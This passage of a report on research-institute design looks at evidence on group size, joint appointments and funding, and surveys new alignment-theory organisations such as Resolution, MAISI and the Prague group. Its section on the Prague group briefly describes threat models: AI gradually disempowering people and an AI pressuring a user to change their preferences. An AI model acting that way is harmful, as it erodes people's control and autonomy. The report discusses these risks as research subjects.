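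A department that loses its best mathematician still loses that person's theorems, even if everyone else carries on as before. In later work, Waldinger compared the dismissals with the damage that Allied bombing did to university buildings. According to Clarivate, a company that sells research data, he found that losing 10 percent of the people cut a department's output four times as much as losing 10 percent of the facilities, and that the effect lasted longer. This was true of laboratory sciences as well as mathematics. A new institute with a fixed budget should probably take more care over hiring than over its facilities.

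### Small groups

Janelia originally limited its groups to six people, while Arc allows 18. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) give some support to the smaller limit in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 and found that small teams more often than large ones produced work that later researchers treated as a new starting point.

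Their measure depends on how later papers cite the original. Suppose a paper *P* cites a set of older sources. Some later papers cite *P* but none of its sources, which suggests that *P* has replaced them. Others cite both *P* and its sources, which suggests that *P* added to an existing line of work. A third lot cite only the sources and ignore *P*. If the numbers of these papers are $n_i$, $n_j$ and $n_k$, the disruption score is

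$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

For instance, if six later papers cite only *P*, two cite both *P* and its sources, and two cite only the sources, then *D* is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. The score runs from −1 to 1. The calculation is also explained on AcaWiki, a site that summarises academic papers.

The pattern appears even among teams of one to ten people, The Conversation reported, so giant collaborations like the one behind the HapMap do not fully explain it. In the same article, John Walsh, who studies how science works, suggests that small teams take more risks because less money and fewer careers are at stake.

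One reason for caution is that researchers choose the size of their team to suit the problem. Mapping a fly's brain, for example, requires a large team. In a 2017 version of the study, Wu, Wang and Evans acknowledged that differences in topic and research design explain part of the relationship. The score also depends on citation habits. A paper with a long list of sources gives later authors more chances to cite one of them, which lowers *D* regardless of the paper's content. Work with a low score can still be valuable. The improved versions of GCaMP were valuable precisely because they developed an existing tool.

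The number of authors on a paper can also differ from the size of a research group. Janelia's small groups often combined for big projects, and a professor with 18 people may publish most papers with two or three of them. The study therefore provides little evidence about the best limit on group size.

Older research comes closer to that question. *Organizational and institutional influences on creativity in scientific research* (Heinze, Shapira and colleagues, 2009) reviews a UNESCO study from the 1970s that covered more than 1,200 research groups in six countries and included mathematics among its fields. Output per person fell markedly once a group had more than four to six members, especially in academic natural science. Larger groups could match smaller ones if they had a coherent programme and a leader who spent a lot of time on research. This fits Janelia's belief that group leaders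 should do experiments themselves. But the extra members of a university group are often students, who publish less than the professor, so some of the fall may not reflect how well the group worked.

Heinze and colleagues added 20 case studies, 15 in nanotechnology and five in human genetics. They asked 185 experts to name especially creative work, combined the nominations with a list of prizewinners, and interviewed the scientists and people who knew them. The groups typically had six to eight members when they did the work, and small size was an important influence in 15 of the 20 cases. Most groups also had stable funding and could get help from people with a wide range of technical skills.

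Such a group looks a lot like one at Janelia. But the method has the same weakness as the one Janelia's planners used. All 20 groups had succeeded, so there were no failures to compare them with.

The cases are more useful for showing how long recognition can take. One group leader worked on a single problem for about ten years before other scientists accepted the results as new and useful. In another case, an experiment contradicted an established theory, and the result went unexplained for about nine years. Anyone reviewing either group at five years would have had to judge the work before its outcome was known.

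### Joint appointments

A joint appointment is the most visible link between a hybrid institute and a university, and one of the least tested. Researchers name two employers more often than they used to. Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson (2019), in *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia*, examined 22 million articles by more than 15 million authors in 40 countries. The share of authors who listed more than one institution rose from about 10 percent in 1996 to 16 percent in 2019. The share of articles with at least one such author rose from 10.5 to 21.2 percent in mathematics and from 18.9 to 35.6 percent in physics.

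Authors in leading journals are more likely to have several affiliations. Well-known scientists get more offers, so this correlation doesn't show that a second affiliation improves their work. Universities have an incentive to make those offers because any paper with their name on it raises their score in rankings that count papers by affiliation.

Hottenrott and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary institutions. A university has four researchers, a college three and an institute two. Each researcher writes one paper, so the college ranks above the institute. If two of the university's researchers add the institute's name to their papers, the institute moves above the college, although no one has done more research. The same double counting affects any attempt to credit Perimeter with its associates' papers.

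Government funding seems to have encouraged researchers to hold several affiliations. From the early 2000s, many countries set up competitions that gave large grants to selected universities and research centres. After France and Norway introduced theirs, the likelihood that an author had several affiliations rose by about 11 percentage points more than in countries without such schemes. In the United States, where five of the six institutes are, the share of such authors has stayed at around 9 percent since 1996, so the American hybrid institutes are evidently not part of a general move towards double posts.

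Researchers have good reasons to want a second post. Hottenrott and Lawson (2021), in *What's Behind Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia*, surveyed academics in the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan. Those who had sought a second research post themselves often wanted contacts and resources, while those with posts for other purposes more often wanted extra income. This fits what Arc's affiliates and Perimeter's associates get from their institutes. But neither study measures whether researchers do better work once they have the equipment and colleagues they wanted.

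### How strong is the evidence for each feature?

The table ranks the features by how convincing the evidence is, strongest first. Ranking them by the size of the possible benefit would change the order.

| Feature | Best evidence | Fields | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong researchers near doctoral students | Forced dismissals (Waldinger) | Mathematics | 1930s; some students lost a supervisor midway |
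| New neighbours | Forced moves (Catalini) | Most sciences, on one campus | Joint papers are only part of an institute's results |
| Long, flexible funding | Matched comparison (Azoulay and colleagues) | Life sciences only | More money came with it |
| Small groups | Citation patterns and case studies (Wu, Wang and Evans; Heinze and colleagues) | Many fields, but the detailed cases are in nanotechnology and genetics | Problems determine team size too |
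| Joint appointments | Trends and a survey (Hottenrott and colleagues; Hottenrott and Lawson) | Many fields | No measure of the effect on research |
| Tenure, relief from teaching, shared technical groups | The institutes' own experience | Mostly biology and physics | No comparison group |

Long funding ranks third because a committee chose who received it, whereas nobody at Göttingen or Jussieu was chosen for talent. But it is the only feature in the table with an estimated effect on papers in the most-cited 1 percent. An institute's founders might reasonably care most about that effect, but the estimate comes from laboratory biology.

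The bottom row covers some of the features that institutes advertise most. Perimeter and Flatiron both offer professors time away from teaching, but none of these studies compares theorists who teach with similar ones who don't. The extra time seems likely to help a theorist prove more theorems, but teaching might also bring in good doctoral students, whom an isolated institute would have to find some other way. As for tenure, HHMI's investigators could lose their funding without losing their university jobs, so their success can't show what would happen to people with neither tenure nor a job to return to.

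Shared technical groups are probably more valuable than their place in the table suggests. The best studies of research organisation could not have detected their benefit, because the Paris theorists had little equipment to move and German mathematicians of the 1930s had no software to maintain. The case for such groups rests on particular tools, such as HumanBase and GCaMP, that outlasted the people who first made them. That case is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many engineers a new institute should hire.

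An institute could improve on this evidence at little expense. Perimeter has far more good applicants for postdoctoral posts than it can accept. If it chose by lottery among the last few dozen on its shortlist and followed all of them, accepted or not, for ten years, it would learn more about its own effect than it has from two federal evaluations.

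## Hybrid and independent organisations already working on alignment theory

Most organisations that work on alignment theory are too young for a ten-year follow-up of the people they hired. The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague dates from 2022, and the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and Resolution both started in 2026. But their founders have explained which structures they chose and why, and the structures are very different. The Prague group works inside a university and gets extra support from a nonprofit. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute will borrow professors for a semester, while Resolution employs its own researchers and has no university partner.

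### Prague: a university group with a nonprofit beside it

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group formed at Charles University around the researchers Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak. It belongs to the university's Center for Theoretical Study, a small institute that also has statistical physicists, evolutionary biologists and anthropologists. The center's *Thursday Seminars* describes an effort, similar to the Santa Fe Institute's, to break down boundaries between disciplines.

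A separate nonprofit supports the group, letting it pay competitive salaries and giving it more flexibility than a university department usually has. One of the first people the group wanted to hire was a project manager with research experience, a post few departments could offer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, was among the early backers.

The founders had several reasons for keeping a tie to a university. They thought people in AI safety underrated how much knowledge universities contain, and they wanted easy access to it. They considered some academic incentives dysfunctional but valued some academic norms, which they expected critics to hold them to. They also had recruits in mind, since someone who hopes to become a professor gives up less by joining a university group than by working alone or at an unusual think tank.

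Students can also earn a master's or doctoral degree through the university half by writing their dissertation with the group and taking the university's required courses. Perimeter and Flatiron both need other institutions to grant degrees. The founders did not explain who has the final say if the university and the nonprofit disagree, though this matters less for a handful of people than it would for an institute of Broad's size.

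The group's research starts from what it calls an alignment interface, the boundary between two systems with different goals. One lies between an AI and its developers, and another between the developers and the rest of society. The Prague group expects the problems at these interfaces to interact strongly. For example, an AI that is good at understanding and persuading people could disrupt politics even if it did exactly what its developers wanted. Most researchers, by contrast, study one interface and assume that the others can wait.

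One of the group's main subjects is hierarchical agency. Game theory describes rivals and partners at the same level, such as two companies. The group wants equally good mathematics for the relation between a company and its employees, where each side can influence the other's goals. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, covers only influence from the bottom up. Models of a market and its traders cover influence in both directions but allow too few kinds of interaction.

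People also often want incompatible things. If someone wants both to smoke and to quit, an AI loyal to that person has to choose how to weigh the two wishes, and different choices could lead to very different results. The AI's job might also become easier if it made the person more consistent, and the group considers that kind of pressure on people potentially dangerous.

A critic who replied to the founding announcement thought this was the wrong emphasis, arguing that the interface between developers and a single AI is far harder and more lethal than all the others, and that the skills it requires have little in common with politics. The critic may be right about the difficulty, but many other researchers already work on that interface, so a small group in Prague can study the others without leaving it neglected.

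Progress on the mathematics has been slow. The founders promised longer explanations of their projects within months. Kulveit's essay *Hierarchical Agency: A Missing Piece in AI Alignment* appeared more than two years later, in November 2024, and the theory was still missing then, as its title suggests.

Since then, the group's more prominent work has been social analysis and experiments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles, without any one system seizing power. This applies the idea of interacting interfaces to whole institutions. Two of the co-authors, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, are professors in Canada, so the group seems to be getting the academic contact it wanted. *AI–AI bias* (2025), which Kulveit and Gavenčiak co-wrote, found that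 language models choosing between descriptions of the same product tend to prefer the one a language model wrote. Both results are useful, but they are not the new branch of game theory that the group set out to find.

### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute: a semester away from the department

Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, is co-founder and scientific director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that he took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, and that he announced MAISI in September.

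MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from, and work with, people who build the most advanced models. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has provided an initial US$10 million. The first full research semester starts in January 2027, so the institute has no research record yet.

Santa Fe's external faculty typically visit for a few weeks a year, while MAISI's visitors will be there together for months. Thirty visitors staying for four and a half months contribute about as much time as 11 full-time researchers do in a year. Spending the whole grant on one semester would come to about $333,000 per visitor, so the money should last for more than one semester.

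MAISI has no parent university, but its seminars, working groups and guest lectures should be familiar to visitors. Tsimerman told Be Giant that the institute would not reinvent the wheel and wanted to teach people existing theories quickly.

Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson set a precedent at the University of Sydney in late 2025 with a six-week seminar series. Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'* lists introductory lectures on singular learning theory as well as research talks. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, gave seven of the talks. Chris Olah of Anthropic explained how his team studies the inside of neural networks, and researchers held a session on making sense of the field's competing agendas. The series would have given a newcomer a good introduction, but a list of talks can't show how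 many mathematicians changed subject afterwards.

A semester is still short for someone who has spent 20 years on another kind of mathematics. How much a visitor can do depends on the problem. An algebraic geometer already knows the theorem on singularities that underlies singular learning theory and might contribute within weeks, but would need longer to learn the complexity theory behind debate.

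MAISI will bypass peer review when it needs to and release ideas as lecture notes, blog posts or in other quick formats. Tsimerman said the institute wasn't interested in credit and would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem first. That attitude is easier for a Fields medallist with a chair in Toronto than for an assistant professor who has to return to a department that counts papers. Publishing quickly also lets mistakes through. But the faulty theorem in the debate preprint suggests that the important safeguard is close reading by other theorists, which 30 mathematicians in one place could do for each other.

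On 1 December, in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) also argued to a wider public that mathematics is critical to rigorously understanding the foundations of a technology. It will become clearer in January whether his colleagues agree strongly enough to leave their own research for a semester.

### Resolution: one large independent organisation

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Three of its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist and the other two worked on the alignment team. The other four, including Murfet, came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that pioneered the use of singular learning theory in alignment. Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus.

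Resolution's founders wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. They planned a large office in Berkeley, with some researchers working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. In its first couple of months, Resolution merged with Timaeus, found office space and grew to nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. It was also looking for someone to manage an organisation that might have to grow much further.

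Resolution raised money even faster than it attracted people. It had initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, and in July it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quoted Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, as calling it the funder's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

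Only $108 million of the total is guaranteed. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. In 2017, the Simons Foundation budgeted about $320,000 a year for each person at Flatiron. At that rate, 60 people would cost $19.2 million a year, and the $108 million would last about five and a half years. Resolution will probably spend it faster, because it promises pay well above academic and nonprofit norms and expects large bills for AI models.

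Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and it is also funding MAISI's launch. If it lost interest in alignment theory, two of the field's newest organisations would have to look for money at the same time. Resolution hopes to attract other donors once it has results. It expects a new wave of philanthropy from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public.

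### Why put everything in one organisation?

Resolution's founders do not think any single approach to alignment is very likely to work. They want to pursue many at once, and expect partial success in one area to fill gaps in another. They say this happened when UK AISI's alignment team started working with Timaeus. Singular learning theory might show when in training an intervention would most change a model's behaviour, but not what the behaviour should be. Debate could help with that, since it is meant to help people judge a model's answers.

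Another example is research on calculating a model's behaviour from its weights, which keeps producing conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. A complexity theorist might settle one of them quickly, but first has to hear about it. Resolution wants such specialists in the same building as these researchers and talking to them regularly. The evidence from Paris supports this, since researchers who became neighbours there did start working together. However, researchers in London and Melbourne will miss much of the benefit unless they travel a lot.

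Security is a more practical argument for a large organisation. Developers may demand it before they share unreleased models, and in some cases they may not be free to decide alone who gets access. Good security is expensive, but much of the cost is the same whether it protects one research programme or ten, so a large organisation can divide it among more programmes. This argument relies on a reasonable guess about how developers will behave, and an organisation could pay for excellent security and still be refused access.

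Resolution also wants to automate much of its research, which takes money. One example is the work of formalising resolution of singularities in Lean. A researcher first developed two plans with AI agents, a readable overview and a 112-page version that divided the proof into small steps. One agent then carried out the detailed plan by starting other agents to work out the mathematics, write the Lean code and check that the work stayed on track. Clark reports that the agents took in about 100 billion tokens (fragments of text), 90 percent of which they had already processed before.

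The estimated $135,000 for that week is more than half of what a standard NIH grant pays in a year, so a professor would hesitate to spend it on formalising one known theorem. Resolution's guaranteed funding would cover 800 such formalisations if it spent nothing on anything else. Resolution has also used the resulting library to extend parts of singular learning theory.

But the agents had a published proof to follow. Alignment theorists often have to decide what to prove, and Resolution accepts that AI systems still lack the best human researchers' judgement about this. It therefore uses theory and experiment together, because a false lead that survives an attempted proof may fail an experiment, and vice versa. Both methods will miss some mistakes, particularly when the researchers have simplified the problem so much that the proof is meaningless. The founders cite *Automated alignment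 is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, and do not promise that automation will be ready in time.

Another difficulty with automation is that an AI system that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused. This check may catch a dangerous paper, but it's harder to see how the organisation could build a very good automated researcher that is useful only for safety.

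Small teams in the field have had strong leaders and little administration, and Resolution hopes to keep those advantages as it grows. A handful of research directors, who all report to Irving, will therefore have a lot of freedom to choose their subjects, hire their own people and set the culture of their teams.

A newer team shows how much disagreement this structure can accommodate. The team works on agent foundations, which asks basic mathematical questions about what it means to have goals and make decisions. One well-known result in the field, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the new members explain that joining does not mean they endorse all the organisation's other work, morally or technically, and that they expect to disagree with some of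 its priorities. The looser structure probably helped to recruit them, but it will face a harder test when the directors compete for the same money.

The founders also considered joining an AI company, which would have solved the problems of security and access to models. They chose independence partly so they could speak out if they found alignment was harder than the companies thought. They also believe that safety research at the companies has narrowed to a few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that urgent work would have pulled them in the same direction. They admit that the same thing could happen at Resolution.

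Others have reached similar conclusions about independence. RESI, another new nonprofit, is led by researchers from cryptography and other fields who want to define safety precisely and then design systems that meet the definition. Cryptographers took a similar approach to secure communication, specifying in advance what an attacker must not be able to learn.

### The cost to everyone else

Resolution openly acknowledges that it might do harm. Alignment has too few experienced researchers who could help found an organisation, and Resolution is trying to hire them. Its high salaries will make it hard for universities and small nonprofits to compete. A professor who leaves for Resolution may also stop supervising doctoral students, unless a university offers an adjunct post like Robert Myers's at Waterloo.

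Resolution also does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. It acknowledges that this could reduce their opportunities, and that healthy sciences have usually had strong contact between generations. If the German evidence applies here, this is a serious drawback, since mathematics students there depended far more on the people around them than professors did. The founders have asked for suggestions, such as postdoc-like posts for younger researchers with their own ideas.

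Resolution wants formal relationships with organisations that train new researchers and hopes to share its automation tools with them, although strict security could make that difficult. It has also encouraged donors to support smaller groups. The July grant includes a small budget for Resolution to pass on to outside alignment research and to services that the whole field uses. None of these remedies gives a new PhD a job in the same workplace as an experienced theorist.

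### Iliad: a month of lectures or three months of research

Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, offers newcomers a shorter route into the field. It first ran a pilot research residency with PrincInt, a nonprofit formerly called PIBBSS. In 2026 it replaced the residency with two programmes in London, one for teaching and one for research.

The Iliad Intensive is a course, usually about a month long, that covers learning theory, agent foundations, debate and several other parts of technical alignment. Iliad first announced courses for April, June and August 2026, then added more for September, October and November. It scheduled a three-week version in August to follow its conference in California. Iliad selects participants largely on mathematical strength and offers help with travel and housing.

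The Iliad Fellowship gives researchers three months to work on a project with a mentor. It is mainly for people who have or are working towards a doctorate in mathematics, physics or a related field, but it is also open to people with equivalent experience. Doing well in the course improves an applicant's chance of a fellowship, and fellows can attend the course's lectures. The autumn fellowship started in September and was due to finish around the end of November.

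Iliad can therefore assess fellows before anyone commits to employing them, as Arc does with its smaller awards. Three months is enough to try a problem and perhaps write a paper. Afterwards, Resolution will take some of the fellows who already work independently, but the others still need a doctorate, a postdoc or a grant.

### The Alignment Project: paying people to stay where they are

The Alignment Project, led by UK AISI, funds alignment research without requiring researchers to move. It launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new partners later brought the total to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Fewer than one in 13 applicants won a grant.

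UK AISI reduced the applications to a shortlist of 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their research plans and budgets and explain more clearly how the work would make AI safer. This gave outsiders from fields such as economics some help in making their work relevant, which an ordinary grant committee rarely provides. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the final versions. If all £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, enough to fund a small team for a few years but not a new institute.

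Several of the projects bring established professors into the subject. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are applying mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules when people have their own aims and information. They ask, among other things, what an AI system should remember. Unlike a person, an AI system can be built to forget something on purpose, which may give developers a new way to influence its behaviour.

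Developers can't easily predict which solution a network will reach in training. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on this problem, which is close to the one in singular learning theory. Silverstein and a colleague designed an alternative training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. The grant pays for tests at a larger scale, including whether the method can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

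LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also received a grant. Its proposed "Scientist AI" has one component that suggests hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as few goals of its own as possible.

AI companies provide part of the programme's money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that today's dominant methods may not scale as the company expects, in which case it would be important for outsiders to be working on different ideas. That is a good reason to fund them. Still, a programme that relies on the companies for money could find it awkward to support research that embarrasses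 them. Public and philanthropic partners reduce that risk only if they would replace any funding the companies withdrew.

UK AISI said it would open a second round in the summer of 2026. By then Irving and some of the alignment team that had run the programme were setting up Resolution, so fewer of the people who had chosen the first 60 projects would be there to choose the next ones.

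## Which features would transfer to alignment theory

Alignment theory is a small field, so a new institute can draw experienced people away from existing organisations, as happened when Irving and his colleagues left UK AISI to set up Resolution. Physics and biology are so large that a new institute barely affects the supply of senior researchers. Alignment theory also differs from those sciences in its timescale, standards and equipment.

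### How alignment theory differs from physics and biology

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. The field has plenty of beginners but too few people experienced enough to supervise them. An institute that hires ten senior theorists may therefore cause several groups elsewhere to close.

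Some researchers also expect to have very little time. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to take off within two years might feel there was no time to stand around writing papers. Janelia's first review comes after five years and Arc's term lasts eight years, which would both be too long for such a person. People who expect AGI that soon may be wrong, so an institute has to make sense on both short and long timelines.

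Agreeing on standards for judging research is a less obvious difficulty. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an older debate on a forum for effective altruists, shows how widely researchers can disagree. The opening post argued for breaking alignment into concrete subproblems that academics could solve and publish. One participant replied that researchers can't simply settle on a set of problems while they are still looking for the right ones. Another feared that simplified problems would mislead people into thinking alignment was easier than it is. If all three sat on a review committee, they might disagree about whether a good theorem about a simplified model deserved another five years of funding.

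In alignment research, the scarce resources are computing power and access to frontier models. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. But some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

### When proofs become cheap

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved many open mathematical problems, and two of the results show how this changes what a theory institute should pay for.

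The first concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with *n* true-or-false variables. A formula combines many short clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, and the task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies every clause. Trying all the choices takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant *c* greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is

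$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n\,/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent eventually falls below *cn*, however small *c* is, but the practical saving is negligible. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant in the *O*, the number multiplying *n* is 0.97 for a million variables and reaches 0.5 only at about $10^{77}$ variables. The result matters because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), those problems may still be hard. Theorists now need other reasons to think so.

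People then had to make sense of the proof. Two theorists posted simpler versions within days, and Cook (2026) described another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and a third specialist to verify and study its proof. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its manuscripts a form of raw research data and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

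The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, from 2009, is about quantum computers. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question by making *T* queries to a long string of bits. Its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most 2*T*. The conjecture says that any such polynomial that varies enough has at least one bit that noticeably affects its value. If so, an ordinary computer can look up that bit, then the next influential one, and continue until the polynomial is nearly constant. It can then give the answer for most inputs without having made vastly more queries than the quantum computer.

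In early November a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced that it had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, using its own research system and a non-public Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof, and mentioned graduate students who had built their whole research programmes around the problem.

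In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, four theorists at MIT and Stanford (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explained the argument in four steps, related each to earlier work, and accepted weaker numerical bounds to make the ideas clearer. They took no money from either company and do not intend to publish the article in a journal or at a conference. A department that counts publications would give them no credit for the explanation, but an institute could pay people to write such explanations.

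Proofs like these are cheap. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, some of which it had solved only in special cases. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that these were under 10 percent of the problems OpenAI had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the total at about 4,000 and very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000. The $320,000 that the Simons Foundation once budgeted for a year of one person's work at Flatiron would pay for roughly 30 to 300 successes.

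But mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely, and alignment theory has few problems stated that precisely. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty theorem about debate, for example, but it couldn't have shown whether the arguments of real AI systems tend to be stable, even with stability correctly defined. An alignment institute should therefore mainly support people who can choose problems, state them well and understand the answers.

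Some mathematicians already expect this change. Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the problems solved in October, and couldn't read the AI's paper without AI help. Yet she imagined a mathematical world that would be "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas", in messages reproduced in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). But AI systems may also become better than people at choosing problems, so an institute shouldn't rely on this division of labour for eight years.

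Easily produced proofs also make it harder to judge researchers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI lets authors write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name, and the organisers post every submission publicly. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. A human author must also explain each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes, and STOC's instructions let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

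STOC received 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee expected. The limit of five presumably affects few authors, so it was unlikely to keep the total down. The video is a better idea for an institute to copy. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) endorses similar advice from a group of theory faculty. They want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test understanding more thoroughly, for example by having the candidate explain the work at a blackboard.

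An alignment institute could review its own staff this way, whether they or an AI found the proofs. But a theorist can understand a theorem that has no bearing on real AI systems, so reviewers should also ask which of its assumptions somebody could test on a trained model, and what the theorist would conclude if an assumption turned out to be false.

### Joint appointments

A joint appointment eases the shortage of senior people because a professor can join an institute without leaving a university. The professor keeps tenure and can still supervise students. Students in Waldinger's study depended heavily on the quality of their department, so an institute that takes half of a professor's time does less harm to training than one that takes all of it.

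However, new joint posts are slow to fill. Perimeter and Waterloo advertised theirs in late 2023 for a start the following July, and a tenure decision usually comes about six years after that. Arc's joint searches need two institutions to agree on one person. A researcher who expects decisive developments within two or three years would spend much of that time waiting for committees to decide. The university would also apply its own standards for tenure, and a mathematics department may not know how to judge work on debate.

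The job market could make joint posts easier to create. According to Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), universities with reasonably good finances are still hiring theoretical computer scientists, while many others have cut back or frozen hiring. An offer to pay half a salary might persuade one of the poorer departments to create a post. But departments also need people to teach their new AI degrees, so teaching could easily take up more than the university's half of the job. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) found that universities are competing for philosophers who study AI, so these candidates have more choice.

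The arrangement most likely to transfer is a half-time post for a professor who already has tenure. The university only has to agree to a change of duties, which could take effect within a semester or two. Many mathematicians would welcome this. In October, 32 of them from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends flexible leave and joint appointments, and urges departments to credit new questions, clear explanations and formal proofs when they hire and promote. Such changes would make a joint post less risky for an assistant professor, but departments have had only a few weeks to consider them.

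### Affiliates

The Santa Fe Institute could rely on affiliates because universities already employed many people who wanted to study complexity. Few professors work on alignment theory, but many researchers in complexity theory, statistics and economics have the skills it requires. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project suggest that many of them are willing to work on it. Affiliates also keep their existing jobs, so no other group loses a supervisor.

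Funders should support named people with specific plans. A participant in the forum debate argued that a funder can judge a project under a particular professor on its merits, but suspected that a university given money for an endowed chair in AI safety would let its professors carry on as before and relabel the results.

A weakness of the model is that alignment may remain a sideline, because Arc's affiliates still have to satisfy other funders. However, a theorist needs less money than a biology laboratory, and $200,000 a year could pay for most of a small group. Five years may also be too long a commitment for a subject that changes this quickly. *Philosopher Among New AI2050 Senior Fellows* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, gives some professors who work on AI $1 million over three years. A three-year award of this size would let an alignment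 funder reconsider sooner and give each professor more money per year.

Affiliates would also have trouble getting access to frontier models. A developer that gives one secure office access to an unreleased model is unlikely to let the institute share it with 30 university departments. Affiliates are therefore better suited to work that doesn't need these models, such as the complexity theory behind debate, than to testing whether a theorem's assumptions hold in practice.

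### Long internal funding

An eight-year funding guarantee can be useful even if superintelligence is two years away, because it lets a researcher start on a problem that will matter within months without first writing a grant application.

Short timelines are a stronger argument against long projects. If anything finished after year three has a probability *p* of coming too late, a project that produces results in year five has only 1 − *p* times the value it would otherwise have. At a *p* of 50 percent, its results would have to be twice as valuable, if finished in time, as those of a two-year project for the two to be equally worth funding. Some long projects will meet that standard. The HHMI investigators whom Azoulay and colleagues studied pulled ahead of similar scientists only after four or five years, and an institute that funded only two-year projects would have missed the difference.

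The guarantee is riskier for the institute. Employing one person for eight years costs $2.56 million at Flatiron's 2017 rate, and the skills they were hired for may lose their value. For example, an institute that hired a theorist in 2024 mainly for speed at proving hard theorems might have regretted it by October 2026.

A cheaper alternative is a three-year term. Anyone who had to leave would get two more years of funding, as at Janelia. Theorists would always have at least two years' notice, and the institute would never have to commit more than five years of money at once. The first review should be lenient, as HHMI's was, because reviewers who disagree about what counts as progress can reliably identify only the clearest failures.

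### Small groups and turnover

Janelia combined small groups with high turnover, but an alignment institute should copy only the small groups. One participant in the forum debate argued that progress in a field without agreed methods often comes from one person or a tight-knit group whose members talk constantly. AI agents strengthen the case for small groups because agents can do work that once required several assistants, as Resolution's Lean formalisation showed.

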